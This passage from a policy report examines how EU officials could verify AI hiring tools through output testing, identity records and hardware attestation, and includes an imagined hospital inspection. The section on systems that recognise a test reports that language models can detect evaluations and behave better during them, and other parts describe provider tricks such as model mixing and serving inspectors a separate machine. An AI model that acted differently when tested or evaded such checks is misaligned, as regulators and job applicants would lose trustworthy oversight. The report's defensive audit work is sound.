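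Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to whole passages of text. They altered models, for example by compressing them, and measured how often a test detected the change. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it would miss a typical alteration about 23% of the time. They then tested 31 combinations of a commercial provider and one of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave measurably different outputs from the versions Meta had released. At a 5% false alarm rate, chance would account for only one or two of the 11.

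The test shows that the outputs differ, but not why or whether they are worse, so those results do not prove that any provider cheated. A provider may compress a model to save money or use different software to run it, and customers may never notice the difference.

The comparison was possible because anyone can download Llama. The model inside a hiring tool is usually secret, so an official would need earlier results from the same tool to compare against. An authority could submit 200 invented résumés when a provider registers its tool, keep the scores, and submit the same résumés again during an inspection. A clear shift in the scores would show that something had changed. An announced update could account for this, but a provider that said nothing had changed would need to explain the shift.

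A dishonest provider could make the change harder to detect by using a cheaper model for only some requests. If it did this for one request in five, the average difference would be a fifth as large, and the official would need about 25 times as many samples, or 2,500 queries instead of 100. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text are weak against this kind of mixing and against some forms of compression. Tests that also use the probabilities a model assigns to its words are stronger, but many services do not reveal those probabilities.

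### Systems that recognise a test

A provider could also program its service to treat suspected inspectors differently, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests. The service could easily spot a government email address, 3,000 queries in an hour from a new account, or a batch of résumés that differ only in the name.

With AI, the same thing can happen without a dishonest programmer. Developers and outside researchers have found that advanced language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they detect a test. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. The clues include implausibly neat situations, obvious temptations to misbehave, and wording from published tests.

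A model that recognises a test does not always behave differently, so a good result may still be genuine. Most of the evidence comes from safety tests of chatbots and AI agents. It is unclear how far it applies to a tool that only scores résumés, though one built on a large language model could plausibly detect the same clues.

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can try to suppress its recognition of a test and see whether its behaviour gets worse. A field official can't do this, so the official has to make the queries look ordinary by starting from realistic applications, varying the layout and wording as well as the detail under test, and using a normal customer account at a normal pace. Cen and Alur mention an established version of this method, the "sock puppet audit", in which a program imitates users of an online service.

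A test takes time if it has to look like ordinary use. Comparing selection rates of 20% and 15% requires 1,800 applications, which would look odd if they all came from one small company in an afternoon. Twenty accounts could each submit 18 a day for a working week without attracting much attention, but an agency would have to arrange this in advance, and a visiting official could only use the results.

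An agency can also test whether being recognized changes the results. It could send 200 applications through an account in its own name and 200 similar ones through disguised accounts. If the tool selected 25% of the first set and 15% of the second, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 80 tries. The provider might have an innocent explanation, such as different account settings, which the official could ask to see.

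## Asking an AI system for its identity and status, 2024 to 2026

Test results are easier to interpret if the official knows which system produced them. Inspectors can use a standard port to check what software a car or slot machine contains, but AI systems have no equivalent. Since 2024, researchers have proposed most of the parts needed for one, usually for other purposes, such as letting an AI agent identify itself to a bank.

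### Six questions

A field official would want the same six answers from every deployed AI system. The EU's register of high-risk systems, whose required contents are in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, covers about half of them:

| Question | What the EU register must contain |
|---|---|
| What is the system? | Its trade name and any other reference needed to identify it |
| Who provides it, and who deploys it? | The provider's name and contact details, and the deployer's if it is a public body |
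| Which version is running? | Nothing specific |
| When did it last change? | Nothing |
| What is it approved for? | Its intended purpose, the provider's declaration that it meets the rules, and any certificate from an independent body |
| Where are its logs? | Nothing |

The register describes the product that the provider sells, while the missing answers concern the system that a particular customer is using today.

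Several proposals for AI agents would fill part of this gap. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would give each agent an ID listing its deployer, a hash of its model, its software version, and the dates it was created and last updated. *AIAuditTrack* (2025) includes the version history and an initial risk rating. *AgentFacts* (2025) lists the agent's permissions, its certifications, and its risk level under the AI Act.

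An official may learn little from a version number alone. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) describes a machine-readable file that lists a service's version, its provider and an address for checking its condition. The version refers to what the service does, so the provider can replace the model behind the service and keep the same number. An official would also need the model's hash and the date of the last change.

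The answer about the provider and deployer must name companies that a regulator can hold responsible. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a service, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent registry that ties each agent to a legal person but have not yet tested it in practice.

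### Identifiers and who writes them

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. The ID combines a unique identifier with other information, such as a description of the system, its past incidents and the IDs of any instances that created it. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the aircraft's maintenance history.

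In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates several other agents to do the work. The telephone company stores each calling agent's ID. After victims complain, the police follow the links from those IDs to the original agent and its user. The researchers concede that the police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time. For a hiring tool, an ID for the whole system would usually be enough, because the official wants to know how the tool treats all applicants.

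An attacker could change an ID on its way to the recipient, invent one and attribute it to a trusted company, or attach a genuine ID to a different system. Encryption and digital signatures protect against the first two attacks. The provider can prevent the third by cryptographically linking the ID to each output.

These defences work against outsiders. Chan and colleagues note that the recipient must also trust whoever wrote the ID, but they leave that problem aside. For an inspector it is the main problem, because the company under inspection usually writes the ID. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a regulator that permits only version 2.1 of an agent. According to the paper, if the agent secretly runs version 3.0-beta, the mismatch will reveal the violation. But a provider that wanted to hide the beta version could leave "2.1" in the record.

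Records written in good faith can also be out of date. Chan and colleagues found that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card, the public document that describes the system.

### What large providers already record

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI systems while they run. The ratings draw on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen of the 20 are "currently deployable", which means that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. These are the ones most relevant to a visit:

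| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What an official could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Count of the text each request uses | Currently deployable | How heavily a customer uses the model |
| Region that handles the request | Currently deployable | Whether the provider routes requests outside the EU |
| Customer accounts and request logs | Currently deployable | Which company sent a request, and when |
| Signed tool calls and reasoning | Currently deployable | Little, because outsiders can't verify the signatures |
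| Attestation by protected hardware | Near-term (2 to 3 years) | Which model is running |
| Proof or hardware certificate for each output | Requires research (5 to 10 years) | Which model produced a particular score |

Billing records for the language model behind a tool could help an official check the tool's log. Suppose a hiring tool sends each résumé once to another company's language model. If that company billed the vendor for 1,040 requests in February and the tool's log shows 900 applicants, the official can ask about the other 140. They may be repeated attempts, the vendor's own tests, or applicants missing from the log. The official would need the vendor to share the bill, since the employer has no account with the model's maker.

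The requests themselves may no longer exist. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers exclude their content. Google's standard period is 90 days.

The ratings are also of little use for judging resistance to cheating. Ansari finds that they hold only if the company running the system cooperates. Seventeen of the 20 mechanisms are inadequate against a state that runs its own AI systems, and the other three are only partly effective. A hiring vendor has far fewer resources than a state, but it could also send false data. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two, one of which was for signed tool calls.

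### How hardware attestation works

An attestation is a signed statement, produced by hardware or software, of what program is running on a machine. Hardware attestation relies on a security chip, so the official doesn't have to take the operator's word for it. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, builds on a general design that the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published in 2023. With a common type of security chip, a check could work as follows:

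1. An independent verifier sends the machine a new random number.
2. As the machine starts, it measures each program by calculating its hash before running it. The chip combines these hashes in a protected memory called a register.
3. The chip signs the register's value and the random number with a private key that never leaves the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature and uses the chip maker's certificate to confirm that the chip is genuine. It then compares the register's value with the approved one.
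5. The official receives the result.

The register works like the hash chain in an agent's log. Under the same simplified rule, the chip multiplies the old value by ten, adds the program's hash, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. If the startup software has the hash 31, the operating system 58 and the model 40, the register goes from zero to 31, then 77, then 34, which is the approved value. If someone replaces the model with one whose hash is 41, the register ends at 35 and the check fails. Real chips use much stronger hashes. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer.

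A match shows that the approved program was loaded on this machine. As with slot machines, it does not show that the program behaves well. It also does not rule out that someone altered the program in memory after it loaded. A dishonest vendor could also keep one approved machine for inspectors and score applicants on another.

Sokolov notes that attestation does not remove the need for trust, because the official must now trust the chip's maker and the verifier. The chip must also measure the model itself, which does not happen in every installation. If it measures only the startup software and operating system, the vendor can change the model without affecting the attestation result.

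### Linking attestation to an agent's log

Sokolov proposes connecting this check to an AI agent's log, which records each action, who authorised it and the outcome. The chip then signs the hash of the outcome together with the register's value and the random number. Someone who later changes the outcome can't reuse the signature. This would also make the trick with two machines harder, since a log entry for a real applicant would need a signature from an approved machine.

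A reader without technical training would get two short verdicts. The first is based on the log and classes the action as "authorised", "unauthorised" or, if the record is incomplete, "indeterminate". The second is based on the chip's answer and classes the machine as "attested" if it matches the approved state, "contested" if it doesn't, and "expired" if the answer is too old. An official should be most concerned about an authorised action on a contested machine, because the log shows no problem even though the machine was not in its approved state.

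Sokolov tested the method on one workstation. It classified an unchanged system as "attested", a changed model measurement as "contested", and a replayed answer as "expired". The check also rejected a forged outcome. However, the test used a software imitation of the security chip, an artificial log, and a stand-in value instead of a real model's hash. The experiment shows that the steps work together, but not that they would withstand an attack on real hardware.

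The method is hardest to apply where the model runs on a remote provider's servers. A chip in the employer's computer can attest to the browser that displays the scores, and one in the vendor's server can attest to the program that prepares the résumés. If the vendor sends the résumés to another company's language model, only that company's hardware can attest to the model.

None of the four providers Ansari examined offered this to customers of its models, according to documentation from May 2026. The technology is on sale, though. Google and Amazon rent out protected computing environments, and Nvidia makes AI chips that support them. A vendor that ran a downloadable model on such equipment could probably offer this now. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) still describes verifying information about AI systems remotely as an "open problem".

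Until providers offer attestation, an official may be able to use a system's outputs to check whether it runs the declared model. *FLIPS* (2026) identifies language models by the pseudo-random sequences they produce and needs a few dozen queries to verify one. It can also distinguish copies of the same model that differ in their instructions, randomness settings or compression. The method suits a chatbot better than a hiring tool, which may return only a score.

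### An imagined visit to a hospital

The following visit is imaginary, as are the hospital, the tool and the results. It is set on 6 March 2029, when high-risk hiring tools will generally need logs, and it assumes that the EU has added a status query by then.

A national authority wants to check the AI tools that public hospitals use to screen job applicants. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49* requires public authorities to register their use of most high-risk systems, so the national authority has a list, from which it draws 12 hospitals by lottery. It could not do this for private employers, which may register but don't have to.

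The official arrives unannounced and scans a code on the recruiter's screen to query the tool's identity. The reply gives the tool's name, vendor and version (4.2), and lists its last change as 22:10 on 2 March, four days earlier. The tool is approved for sorting applications, with a recruiter making the final decision. Its log is on the vendor's servers and goes back to September.

The system's name, vendor and purpose match the register, but the register still lists version 4.1. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), if a system no longer counts as the one that was assessed, the old evidence of compliance should not carry over, and the new system should require further documents, monitoring or a separate assessment. The official doesn't yet know whether the update was significant enough for this to apply, so the outdated entry is only a reason to look more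 closely.

The official picks 20 applicants at random from the hospital's own email records and finds all 20 in the log, so large gaps are unlikely. The log's hashes also match the regulator's copies.

The official chooses five applications that version 4.1 scored in February, and the recruiter submits each one three more times. Three applications score within two points of their February results every time. The other two come from nurses with career breaks, and their scores fall below the cut-off of 60, from 66 to about 52 and from 64 to about 51. The official then changes the dates on both résumés to remove the breaks, and the scores rise to 65 and 63.

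The official refers the case to specialists. Two résumés aren't enough to determine how many applicants the update affected or whether the tool discriminates illegally, but the scores fell after the update and recovered when the official removed the breaks, which warrants investigation. The official asks the vendor to preserve version 4.1 and the log, and the hospital agrees to have a recruiter read every application the tool has rejected since 2 March.

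If the scores had stayed the same, the tool would have passed, and the vendor would only have had to correct the register. A missing log might have justified suspension. The vendor's servers provide no attestation, so the official can't confirm that version 4.2 is running, but the drop in scores needs an explanation either way.

Much of this visit depends on things that nobody has built yet:

| Step | What exists in December 2026 | What someone would have to build |
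|---|---|---|
| Choosing the site | A trial version of the EU register | A list of private employers that use such tools |
| Identity query | A legal basis for a digital conformity mark | A standard status record that officials can open |
| Comparison | Register fields for name, provider, purpose and market status | Fields for the version, hash and last change |
| Log sample | Methods for hashing logs, and a duty to log from December 2027 | A common export format, and hash copies at the regulator |
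| Test cases | Legal powers to test, and the recruiter's account | Changing sets of test cases, and data on normal variation |
| Decision | Powers to restrict an unlawful system after an evaluation | Written criteria for passing, referring or suspending it |

The digital CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules, is a useful starting point for the query. The European Commission's *Article 48* allows this mark for high-risk systems supplied digitally, if users can easily reach it through the system's interface or a machine-readable code. The same code could also link to the status record.

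It is uncertain when the register will take effect. The duty to register high-risk systems formally still applied from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. But an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* reports that registration appears to have moved to the second half of 2027. A standard for the status record could take even longer. The original deadline for all standards under the AI Act was April 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service counts only one, on quality management, published by October 2026.

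### Security and trade secrets

The exact version number is useful to an official, but also to an attacker who knows of a weakness in that version. A port that answers queries could give attackers a way into the vendor's servers. A query would also warn a dishonest vendor that an inspection had begun, and the vendor could switch to a more cautious model before the official ran any tests.

One solution is for the vendor to send the regulator a signed status record every hour. The official would read the regulator's copy instead of connecting to the vendor's server, so the vendor would not learn of the visit. The record could be up to an hour old, and the regulator would have to protect a database showing which version of each tool was in use.

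*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that someone could steal an agent's ID. A thief might then pass off another system as an approved one, so the regulator would need a quick way to cancel stolen IDs and notify officials.

The status record need not reveal much about how a system works. A hash doesn't disclose the model's weights, although competitors would learn from a series of hashes how often the vendor updates its product. The written instructions that steer a model may be more valuable, and the record can leave them out. Chan and colleagues suggest showing different information to different readers. The public could see the tool's name, provider and purpose, while only officials could see its version, recent changes and log location.

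Chan and colleagues also warn that IDs could let companies follow users from one service to another, as cookies do on websites. A status record for a hiring tool can avoid this by identifying the system but not the recruiter or applicant.

### Cost and small firms

Marino and Lane cite estimates that compliance with the whole AI Act could make up as much as 17% of a system's total cost, and could reach €400,000 for some types of system. A status query should add only a small part of this, because a well-run provider already knows which version it is running and when the system last changed. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) proposes software that produces compliance records automatically while a company builds or runs its system. Regulators would first have to accept the format, but the company would then pay mainly for setup instead of gathering the evidence again for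 every audit.

Small vendors would still pay more per customer, because the total cost depends little on the number of customers. If the query cost €20,000 a year to maintain, a vendor with 1,000 customers would pay €20 per customer, and a vendor with ten would pay €2,000. A regulator could reduce the difference by supplying free software. Chan and colleagues suggest something similar for people who run their own AI systems and might otherwise lose access to services that require an ID. They base the idea on Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues security certificates to websites.

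Adding register fields would also go against the recent direction of EU policy. The Digital Omnibus removed two of the nine items that providers had to register for systems they judge not to be high-risk despite being in high-risk areas. The Commission's proposal to abolish registration for these systems altogether failed, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

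Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials of IDs in uses with large effects, such as big financial transactions. A trial of the status query could start with hiring tools in public hospitals. The authority would have a list of users there, and small private employers would bear none of the cost.
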